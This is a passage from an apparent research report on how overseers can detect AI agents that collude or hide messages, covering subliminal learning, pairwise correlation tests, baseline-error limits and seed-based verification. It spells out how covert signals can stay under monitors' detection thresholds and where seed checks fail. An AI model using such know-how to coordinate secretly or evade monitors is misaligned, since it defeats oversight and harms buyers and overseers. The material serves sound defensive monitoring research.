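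Newer models agree more easily on how to hide messages, but their agreement is still incomplete. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), independent agents widely agreed on families of schemes but seldom on all the exact choices. Repeated contact can partly replace prior agreement. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), some pairs of current models learned over many exchanges to convey private information in ordinary-looking messages.

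### The nearest evidence for a thin signal

No published study appears to show AI agents coordinating through weak biases that a partner adds up over a long transcript. Existing watermark detectors add up such biases. In experiments, models have sent messages that were hidden from overseers, but a partner could read the signals from one message or a few. The closest evidence that a language model can absorb a faint statistical signal from a large amount of text comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on data that seems unrelated to it.

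In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted sequences and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not change in this way.

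Harmful traits also passed to students in another experiment, where the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers, including calls for violence, to neutral questions nearly 10 percent of the time. The rate was less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. Neither human inspection nor an AI judge reliably found references to the traits in the filtered data.

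Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the transfer as a small, consistent push that accumulates. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers gradually pushes the student's activations in the same direction. When the researchers reset the student's activations along that direction to their original values, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. Larger, unrelated pushes can drown out the signal under some training methods.

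A shared starting model acts much like a key. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between different models except GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. They also proved that if a teacher and student start from identical weights and the teacher takes a small training step, a small step of imitation will move the student towards the teacher, whatever data is used. Blank and colleagues found that the direction for a trait in Qwen helped predict numbers written by a biased Qwen teacher, but the corresponding direction in another model, OLMo, made the predictions worse.

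More data also helps, as it does for a keyed receiver. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that adding new examples strengthened the transfer, while training repeatedly on a small set did not have the same effect. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that also processes images and found that the gap between biased students and control students widened with the number of examples.

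Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. In their tests, the transfer was strongest for add-ons of medium size, or "rank", and vanished when they trained the whole model. When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, the transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, and a fully trained student 3 percent. Full training did produce the effect, though only with vastly more data, so "artifact" seems too strong a word.

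Nief and colleagues also found that the effect can depend on the prompt. They trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, under a prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, one version of the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals. Under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen, it did so in 0.9 percent, below the original model's 8.9 percent. A sender's signal might therefore disappear if the sender doesn't control how its partner is later prompted.

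The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had animal-loving teacher models paraphrase unrelated sentences, and rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases raised its students' preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points compared with those of a neutral teacher. The increase was still 18 points when all the sentences were hostile to dolphins. Of the five animals tested, only dolphins and eagles showed strong effects, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. If a platform rewords messages with a biased paraphraser, the paraphraser can add a trace even while preserving the meaning, at least if a copy of the same model later trains on the text.

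Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a teacher model acting as a judge can pass a trait to a student through the scores it gives the student's answers, without writing any of the text. The transfer stopped when they removed the difference in scores between the biased judge and its control. They detected no transfer when the judge and the student were different models.

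Some forms of hidden influence do cross between models. In one, called phantom transfer, a biased teacher model answers everyday questions, and filters remove visible references to its preference. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and AI judges could often identify, so the transfer between models may depend on meaning. In another, researchers take an existing set of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and select pairs by how well they fit a biased instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes such a test, with 25,000 pairs selected from 740,000 to carry traits like sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. A method called SALVE could recover written prompts that reflected the hidden trait. An overseer can therefore sometimes work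 out what a large body of data would teach a model, even if no single example reveals it.

The most relevant result for agents that only exchange messages comes from Cloud and colleagues. When they put the teacher's data in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it, the model's preferences did not move towards the teacher's. Reading is not always harmless, though. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues found that the amount of influence possible without visible traces differs across reading in context and two kinds of training.

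So the two suppliers' agents would be more exposed if their operators regularly retrained them on the shared correspondence. In that case, an overseer with access to the same starting model could also train one copy on the logs and another on correspondence it trusts, then compare how the two behave. The overseer would have the same advantage as the student, since both would start from the model that makes the faint signal readable.

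## Testing agents together instead of one at a time

The monitor described so far compares one agent's outputs with what that agent would honestly have written. But two agents can coordinate even when each one's outputs exactly match its honest baseline, because the coordination can be entirely in how their outputs relate to each other.

Suppose two coins are each fair but always land the same way up. No test of one coin's tosses will find anything wrong, because they come up heads half the time, in random order. Comparing both coins reveals the link after about twenty tosses, since two independent fair coins would match twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Statisticians call the behaviour of one coin alone its marginal distribution, and the behaviour of the two together their joint distribution.

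The earlier coin that followed a secret list also looked fair on its own. But if a second coin follows the same list, each coin gives the monitor some information about the list. How much this helps depends on how closely the coins follow it. If each lands on the listed side 52.5 percent of the time (a nudge of 0.05), the two match only 50.125 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.0025. At the false-positive rate and power used for the running example, a monitor with the list would need about 7,600 tosses of one coin, while a monitor comparing the two coins without the list would need about 3 million tosses of each.

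### Why one agent's history can reveal nothing

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, applied this idea to bidding agents. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who tested watermarks.) They split each bid into a part that public information explains, such as the size of the order, and an unexplained remainder called the residual. Honest agents have independent residuals. The residuals of coordinating agents have a common component, which in the simplest case gives

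residual = √ρ · z + √(1 − ρ) · e

Here z is a random draw that the agents share in that round, e is the agent's own draw, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' residuals. If z and e are independent and standard normal, the residual is also standard normal for any ρ, because its variance is ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1.

If the agents get a new z every round, each agent's history is a series of independent normal draws, exactly like an honest agent's. Any test of one agent's history therefore has power equal to its false-positive rate, as with a perfectly hidden message, no matter how strong the correlation between agents is or how many rounds the monitor collects.

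Xu and colleagues compared tests of single bidders with tests of pairs in simulated markets where two of eight bidders coordinated. Six statistics computed from one bidder's residuals, covering their distribution and their pattern over time, had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55 with up to 10,000 rounds. With 20,000 rounds and perfectly matched residuals, a set of single-bidder tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent flagged 2 percent of cases. Tests that compared pairs of bidders detected the coordination in 100 percent of cases on the same data.

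The result fails if the shared signal persists from one round to the next, because high bids then tend to follow high bids, and a monitor can see this in one agent's history. When the shared signal had a correlation of 0.3 with its own previous value, the corresponding correlation in the agent's residuals was 0.23. The residuals' correlation was 0.40 when the signal's was 0.5, and 0.78 when the signal's was 0.9. A sender that favours the same words in every message exposes itself for a similar reason.

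Agents can profit by matching their bids even when each agent's bids look normal on their own. Suppose two agents each bid anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller gets 2/3 on average if the bids are independent but only 1/2 if they are always identical. In procurement, where the lowest bid wins, matching raises the average winning price from 1/3 to 1/2. Taking turns has the opposite effect. If one agent bids high exactly when the other bids low, the seller in the first auction gets 3/4 on average. To profit, a ring that takes turns must therefore change how high or low its members bid overall, and a test of one agent's prices might detect that.

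Matching doesn't always benefit the bidders. Against an outsider who always bid 0.9, it cut the pair's average profit from 0.0093 to 0.0050, because they won less often. But it raised the pair's profit in every case Xu and colleagues checked where outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably.

Some proposed audits instead measure how much more an agent could have earned by systematically changing its own bids. In simulation, coordinating agents did no worse on this measure than honest agents with equally variable bids, so an audit lenient enough to pass the honest agents would also pass the coordinating ones. Xu and colleagues have not proved that this holds in general.

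### How many rounds a joint test needs

In the simulations, the smallest correlation that a pairwise test could detect half the time was about 3.1/√N after N shared rounds, allowing for the number of pairs tested. For a correlation of 0.053, this gives

N = (3.1 / 0.053)² ≈ 3,400

Detecting it 90 percent of the time would take about 6,900 rounds. Two suppliers that met in one tender a week would take 65 years to complete even 3,400 rounds. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take only 38 rounds.

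### Correlation without a message

The figure of 0.053 comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues deployed 20 language models from 19 developers under three different prompts each, making 60 agents. All the agents bid on the same synthetic orders in a simulated auction, for 200 rounds at each of five sampling temperatures. The researchers removed the part of each bid that the order's features explained, then correlated the residuals between the two agents in each pair, for the 60 pairs that shared a model and the 1,710 that did not.

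They did this with auditors of different strength. The simplest used two of each order's six features. The strictest used all six, along with their squares and interactions, and judged each bid by a formula fitted to other bids.

| Temperature | Same model, simplest auditor | Same model, strictest auditor | Different models, strictest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.070 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.0001 |
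| 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.028 | −0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | 0.028 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.053 is 0.030 to 0.078. For pairs that shared a model, the strictest auditor's interval excludes zero only at a temperature of 0.3. The decline with temperature is better supported, since a change that steep would arise by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. Correlations also varied by developer, from −0.05 to 0.17 at a temperature of 0.3. Many of the models were small or several generations old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may behave differently.

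No agent in this experiment sent a message, and no one told the agents to coordinate. Two deployments of one model process the same order with the same weights, so they tend to have the same quirks. For example, both may bid slightly high on large orders that are also urgent. Any quirk that the auditor's formula misses stays in both residuals and acts as the shared draw, z. Raising the temperature adds separate randomness to each agent's bids, which makes their shared quirks harder to detect. The firms that deploy the agents may not know that their bids are correlated.

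Agents that tend to make the same choices can also meet without arranging it. *More than Independent* (2026) studies copies of one model that share a wiki. A copy that holds an answer and a copy that needs it can find each other in an empty wiki only by choosing the same page title. The paper cites evidence that two copies of a model give the same answer far more often than two people do.

Models from different developers can look much more alike on other tasks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task, since competent forecasters all approach the same truth, while bidding has no single right answer. The way Spiro measures errors probably contributes too. An error is the forecast minus the outcome,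 so two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

### When honest bidders are already correlated

Xu and colleagues collected 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days on Ethereum to see how a joint test would perform in a real market. Ethereum is a blockchain on which specialised firms bid to have their block of transactions added next. For a screen to have a false-positive rate of 5 percent, its threshold must be the correlation that only 5 percent of honest pairs exceed. If honest bidders were independent, that threshold would fall towards zero as the records grew.

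The table shows results for 55 pairs that shared at least 3,000 rounds. Shuffling the rounds shows how much correlation would arise by chance.

| Rounds used | Correlation exceeded by 5% of pairs | The same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

More data reduced the chance correlation but barely changed the real correlation, some of which came from operators that lawfully bid under several identities. In the full data, the threshold was 0.81 after removing pairs known to share an operator, and 0.50 after also removing pairs that submitted their bids at nearly the same time. The second removal assumes that such bidders share infrastructure, so 0.50 is too low if some of them are real competitors.

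Both thresholds are at least 20 times as high as sampling error would require after 20,000 rounds, and a longer audit would not lower them. Two agents with a correlation of 0.053 would fall far below both. Some of the remaining pairs may also have been coordinating undetected, since the researchers could exclude only the pairs they had reason to link.

The most suspicious-looking bidders were five pairs of identities that had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other for the lead. A screen for conspiracy would have flagged these pairs first, but they had an innocent explanation, since both identities in each pair belonged to the same operator.

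Xu and colleagues conclude that overseers should count the independent decision-makers in a market rather than try to separate conspiracy from lawful shared control. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, where a bidder's share is how often it held the top bid. On one day, 40 bidding identities gave an index of 0.066, equivalent to about 15 equal-sized bidders. Grouping the identities by known operator raised the index to 0.228, equivalent to about 4.4 bidders. Adding groups inferred from similar bidding raised it to 0.278, or about 3.6 bidders.

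Correlation was good at identifying pairs with the same operator, with an AUROC of 0.95. But the known pairs came from only six operators, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.99. Without operator labels, correlation also made serious mistakes, such as merging two separate operators that together held 17.5 percent of the top bids.

Copies of a model can be counted in a similar way. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, using the formula N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.68. At the bidding agents' correlation of 0.053, ten agents would count as about 6.8.

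The language-model experiment and the auction data describe different agents, because Ethereum's bidders do not run language models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they connect the two by argument rather than measurement. Honest agents on a procurement platform could be more correlated than Ethereum's bidders or much less correlated.

### What to compare in text

A monitor can correlate bids directly because each bid is a single number, but with text it has to choose which features to compare. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) explains that two outputs are independent only if no function of one correlates with any function of the other. A monitor that compares the wrong features may therefore find no correlation even when the outputs are dependent.

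Comparing every possible pair of words takes a lot of data. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that if two variables have n and m possible values, a test of independence needs at least on the order of √(nm)/ε² observations, where ε is their distance from independence. By this bound, two vocabularies of 10,000 words require 5,000 times as much data as two yes-or-no features.

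Researchers who look for coordinated accounts on social media start by guessing what the accounts are trying to do. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) gives the example of accounts promoting a disinformation site, where the natural feature to compare is the links they share. Other features include words, hashtags and when the accounts are active.

Combining several features reduces the data needed. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) shows that combining M independent features of equal strength lowers the detection threshold by a factor of √M. With four such features, the 3,400 rounds would fall to about 850. For AI agents, Ghanem proposes combining wording, message timing, tool calls and the relation between what an agent writes and who wins. The results published so far are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how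 well this works.

In the procurement example, one agent writes the signal and the other only reads it, so their texts need not be correlated. The monitor could instead compare the sender's words with the reader's bids, which would work if "delivery" always meant "bid high". But if the key sets a new split at every step, a monitor without the key would find no such relation and would have to compare the two agents' bids with each other.

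Text from honest agents can also be very similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. It measured cosine similarity, a score near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for the closest match, and treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 0.05 percent of answers to different prompts were that similar, compared with 20 to 32 percent of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. A monitor with a threshold based on unrelated messages would therefore flag many honest agents that were answering the same tender.

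Whether similarity counts as honest depends partly on the analyst's choice of baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed multiple-choice tests on which models had seemed to agree too often. Much of the excess agreement disappeared once they accounted for question difficulty. They also proved that a flexible enough account of shared circumstances can explain any correlation, and they consider the right baseline for free text unclear. Iannucci and colleagues studied seven types of activity in 26 known influence campaigns. For most of these types, their definition of chance affected whether theory predicted that a campaign was detectable.

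The monitor needs to determine whether two agents' outputs are still related after accounting for everything both agents read. Shah and Peters, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), proved that no test can do this in general. If a test on continuous data keeps its false-positive rate at or below a chosen level however shared context influences the agents, its power (the chance of detecting a real dependence) never exceeds that level. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, shows that if the false-positive rate only has to hold in the limit of large samples, a test can reliably detect any dependence above a chosen size, but no test can detect every dependence.

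The problem becomes much easier if the monitor knows what each agent would produce on average in a given context, as *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) points out. A platform could work this out if it could run the suppliers' models with their private prompts, but it would have to estimate it if it saw only the messages.

Another approach uses the other agents in the group as the baseline. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, read the internal activations of agents that all ran the same model. They scored each pair by the concepts the two agents shared more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. When honest agents had the same role, the average AUROC was 0.78 after one round and 0.92 after three. In scenarios with different roles, such as a developer and its reviewers, it was 0.52 after one round,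 because honest pairs also shared concepts that the others lacked.

Even the 0.92 may be too optimistic, because the experimenters had told the colluders to collude. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) used the same scenarios to test detectors that read individual agents' activations, and found that these mostly detected the instruction to collude. When they removed the instruction, their best detector's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from agents that had refused to collude fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

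Counting decision-makers may be more practical for text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could tell apart even adapted versions of the same base model by their writing, though less well after they altered obvious cues. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether two conversations come from the same agent. A platform could use such methods to find that two suppliers' agents run the same model. That would be a reason to count them as fewer than two independent bidders, but not evidence that they had exchanged a message.

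## Why more data can stop helping

In the auction data, correlations between honest bidders set a detection threshold that more data could not lower. A text monitor has a similar limit when its baseline for honest outputs is slightly wrong.

In the running example, a monitor without the key looks for a fall of 0.035 percentage points in the share of the leading token, from 70 percent to 69.965 percent. Chance variation in that share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 0.046 points after a million tokens and 0.008 points after 32 million. But if the monitor's baseline for honest agents is 70 percent when they actually produce 69.965 percent, honest text will look exactly like colluding text, and collecting more tokens will not reduce this error.

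If the monitor knows the honest share only to within η, it has to ignore any fall smaller than η and leave the usual margin for chance on top. To detect a nudge that lowers the share by Δ, it then needs

n = 19.1 · p(1 − p) / (Δ − η)²

tokens, where p is the honest share and 19.1 comes from the false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and the power of 90 percent.

| Possible baseline error (η), compared with the nudge's effect (Δ) | Tokens needed |
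|---|---|
| None | 32 million |
| One quarter | 58 million |
| One half | 130 million |
| Nine tenths | 3.2 billion |
| Equal or larger | No amount is enough |

These lengths assume that the baseline happens to be right for the pair under test. If the baseline is instead wrong in the direction that masks the signal, no amount of text is enough unless the nudge's effect exceeds 2η.

### SNR walls in radio

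Radio engineers call this limit an SNR wall. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) defines it as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below which a detector cannot work robustly, however long it observes. The simplest case is the energy detector, which, like the simple warden of Bash and colleagues, measures only the average power it receives.

Suppose the true noise power lies somewhere between σ²/ρ and ρσ². To avoid false alarms when the noise is at its strongest, the detector has to set its threshold at ρσ² or higher. When the noise is at its weakest, a signal of power P gets past that threshold only if P + σ²/ρ is greater than ρσ². Dividing by σ² gives

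SNR wall = ρ − 1/ρ

With an uncertainty of 1 dB, ρ is 1.26 and the wall is 0.46, so the detector can miss a signal nearly half as powerful as the noise. If the warden had known the noise power only to within half a percent, he could not have relied on detecting pulses that added 1 percent to it, however many he received.

Simulations show the same effect. In *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010), a noise uncertainty of 0.33 dB cut an energy detector's detection rate to 28 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, while other hardware faults left the detection rate above 99 percent. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) reports that extra samples hardly changed an energy detector's detection rate when the noise level was uncertain, but kept raising the rates of the paper's own methods.

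A detector can lower the wall by using what it knows about the signal. A receiver that knows the transmitted pattern can add up M pulses before measuring the power, which lowers the wall by a factor of M. This works as long as the receiver stays aligned with the pattern.

Eigenvalue detectors look for correlation in the received samples, for instance between several antennas. They don't require the noise power to be known, but they do require knowledge of how correlated the noise itself is. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that uncertainty about this correlation gives one such detector an SNR wall too, which is a signal-to-noise ratio below which it can't detect the signal reliably, however many samples it uses.

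In text, the partner is the receiver that knows the pattern, and a fresh split protects it almost completely from baseline errors. If honest agents choose the leading token slightly less often than the partner expects, the error raises the partner's sum about as often as it lowers it, because that token is in the favoured half at about half of the steps. The partner therefore still needs about 15,000 tokens.

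### A temperature error of 0.05 percent

The leading token's score in the running example is ln(0.7 / 0.03), or 3.15, above each of the others. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1 + ε lowers its probability by about

0.7 × 0.3 × 3.15 × ε = 0.66ε

This equals 0.00035 when ε is 0.00053, so a temperature error of about 0.05 percent has the same effect as the nudge. The two changes are indistinguishable here because the other ten tokens are equally likely, so either change can alter only the leading token's share.

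A monitor set to a temperature of 1 when the real value was 1.0005 would flag about 90 percent of honest pairs after 32 million tokens. If its threshold were raised to allow for the error, it would flag colluding pairs no more often than honest ones. The figure of 32 million tokens is therefore a best case, which holds only if the monitor's value for the effective temperature is accurate to much better than 0.05 percent.

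More varied text partly solves this problem. Suppose a step has three possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature error shifts more of the probability to the rarest token than the nudge does, so the monitor could estimate the temperature from the text and look for shifts that temperature doesn't explain. But estimating the temperature removes about 94 percent of the evidence, so the monitor needs about 16 times as much text.

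Operators are unlikely to set a temperature of 1.0005 by mistake. But without the key, a monitor can't distinguish a fresh split from random noise of ±0.05 in every token's score, and rounding errors of that size would flatten the distribution just as much.

The square root law also stops applying when there is a wall. A sender whose average effect stays below η can keep its nudge at the same strength as the text accumulates, so the length of its message can grow in proportion to the amount of text. If a platform knew the effective temperature only to within 0.5 percent, a nudge of about 0.15 would stay hidden however much text there was. At that strength, the procurement pair could send about six bits a day.

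### Where baseline errors come from

Rounding is the smallest source of error, but it can be large enough to change a model's output. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. But the order of the additions changes when the server processes a request alongside a different number of others. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs.

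*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over 50 runs, processing each test prompt alongside random others. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The errors are therefore largest at the steps where more than one token is plausible, which are also the steps that can carry a signal. The pattern was similar across four models and four types of processor, and the variation grew with the number of prompts processed together.

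*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) found a relative entropy of 0.0008 per token between a standard serving program and the training software for the same model. The nudge of 0.05 has a relative entropy of about 0.0006, even for someone who knows the split. In the running example, random errors of about 0.057 in each score would produce a mismatch of 0.0008. If all of that noise were on the agents' side, it would appear to flatten honest text about 1.3 times as much as the nudge does, and the monitor could not detect the nudge with any amount of text.

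A more precise number format would help. *Relax* (2026) reports that switching from BF16 to FP16 cut the average difference in log-probability between training and serving software from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The flattening grows with the square of the noise, so a similar improvement would shrink it almost sixtyfold. The monitor would then need only about 5 percent more than 32 million tokens, provided its baseline had no other errors. Individual differences can be much larger than the average, though. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences in probability of up to 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

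A small change in the prompt can affect outputs much more than rounding does. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different outputs on different processors solely because the date had changed. A platform that cannot see the suppliers' private instructions lacks much more of the prompt than the date.

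Changes to the serving software can also go unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. They also cite a comparison of companies serving the model Kimi K2, which found that some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they called tools. Honest agents on any of these services would have looked abnormal to a monitor with an older or idealised baseline.

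Suppliers often fine-tune their models, which changes the output distribution even when there are no hidden messages. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, therefore consider small shifts uninformative as evidence of hidden messages. Yang and colleagues found that the number of plausible next tokens also depends on the task, so a monitor that learned its baseline from technical specifications would misjudge a negotiation unless it could recompute the probabilities at every step.

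### When tokens count for less than one

A monitor that knows the exact probability of each token given the preceding text can add up its scores as if the tokens were independent. With an approximate baseline it can't, because one misjudgement about a message's topic or tone affects many of its tokens. If the scores of m tokens in the same message have an average correlation of r, then n tokens provide only as much evidence as

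n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. For messages of 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.05, this divides the sample by about 3.5, so the monitor would need about 110 million tokens instead of 32 million.

An error that affects every message is worse, because m then equals n and the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. For the effective sample size to reach 32 million independent tokens, the correlation shared by all the tokens would have to be below about 0.00000003.

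In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) provide some evidence of such clustering. They regenerated honest responses with the same random numbers and counted the tokens that came out differently. Responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained an average of 4.61 such mismatches. If these had been scattered independently over responses of equal length, 99 percent of responses would have had at least one, but only 74.8 percent did. Differences in length explain some of this gap. Their monitor counts responses instead of tokens, so it doesn't need the tokens within a response to be independent. Karvonen and colleagues drew their test tokens at random from many responses, so a monitor that checks a few responses in full may need more tokens than they report.

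### Replay, calibration and randomised comparisons

An overseer can get a much better baseline by running the logged prompts through a trusted copy of the model. To do this, the overseer needs the model's weights, the sampling settings and the complete prompts, including private instructions. This avoids errors caused by differences in date, task and model version, but rounding differences remain unless the copy runs the same way as the original.

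Engineers can now also remove much of the rounding difference. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in a model's linear layers, which do most of its computation, and got identical results from three types of processor in all seven test cases. Results from other parts of the model, such as attention, could still differ. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that removed every difference in token probability between a training program and a serving program. But the suppliers would have to run such software themselves.

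A platform that cannot run the suppliers' models can calibrate its monitor on control runs by agents it knows to be honest, but those runs also vary by chance. With 10 million control tokens, the monitor's power in the running example could never exceed about 25 percent, however long it watched the suspected pair.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues build this uncertainty into their monitor. They count how many of 125 honest responses contain a certain kind of mismatch, then use a cautious upper limit for the true rate. Even if none of the 125 contains one, the monitor must allow for a rate of up to 5.6 percent. In return, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1 percent, even if it runs indefinitely and checks after every response. This guarantee holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as during calibration, and if no collusion took place during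 calibration. Monitors that read a model's internal activations also have trouble when conditions change.

Randomised comparisons don't require a known baseline. The platform could decide at random whether an agent has access to a shared file on a given day, and compare what the agent writes with and without the file. Both sets of messages come from the same model and servers over the same weeks, so errors they share cancel out. The comparison takes about four times as much text as a test with a known baseline, or 130 million tokens in the running example, because both sets vary by chance. The platform also has to be able to intervene in the agents' work. The comparison will miss a sender that signals equally in both conditions, and it may raise a false alarm if the file changes what an honest agent would write.

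### Recomputing each draw

Most sampling software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the platform logs the seed, a verifier can use a trusted copy of the model to compute which token each draw should have produced. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when honest providers and verifiers used the same seed.

This changes how much data the monitor needs. If the nudge in the running example came from altered sampling software, it would change about 1.25 percent of the tokens. In the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 0.40 and 1.75 percent of honest tokens failed to match, depending on the model. If the monitor knew the honest mismatch rate and mismatches were independent, it would need roughly 1,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is fewer than even the partner would need. It could also detect messages that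 leave the distribution unchanged, because the sender has to control the random draws to send them.

The limit remains, though. Honest mismatch rates varied between the four models by more than the 1.25 points that the nudge would add, so the overseer has to calibrate each deployment separately. Without that calibration, a test can miss even large changes. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues' main test detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens if the verifier used the same hardware. When the honest reference included two types of processor, the test could not reliably detect the change, even though the change is almost 200 times as large as the temperature error that imitates the nudge. A cruder test, which measured how surprising the tokens were and used no seed, still detected it.

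The sender also must not know or choose the seeds. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated senders that tampered with the sampling software. Their monitor flagged every sender that didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and flagged no honest traffic. When the sender knew the seed and made its changes resemble honest mismatches, the monitor flagged at most 1.7 percent of cases within 250 responses on two of the four models. The overseer should choose the seeds, because *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that a seed can itself carry a message.

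Researchers developed these checks mainly to stop thieves from smuggling out a model's weights, for which a low limit on hidden information is enough. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that their method would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that hidden messages could still carry about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, the procurement pair could hide 500 bits a day, and one bit is enough to fix a tender. The same paper suggests that logging how the server grouped requests and which software versions it ran could bring the figure close to zero.

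Seed checks have a more basic gap when the agents themselves collude. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme protects against tampered serving software, but not against a model that leaks information as part of its intended behaviour. If the nudge arises in the model's own scores, a trusted copy with the same weights and prompt will reproduce it, so every token will match. This is more likely with colluding agents, because operators, not models, usually control the sampling software. The overseer then needs another baseline, such as an earlier version of the model or a copy without the agent's private notes, but each of these differs from the agent in ways unrelated to collusion.

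## Splitting a signal across transcripts, and what monitors must sample

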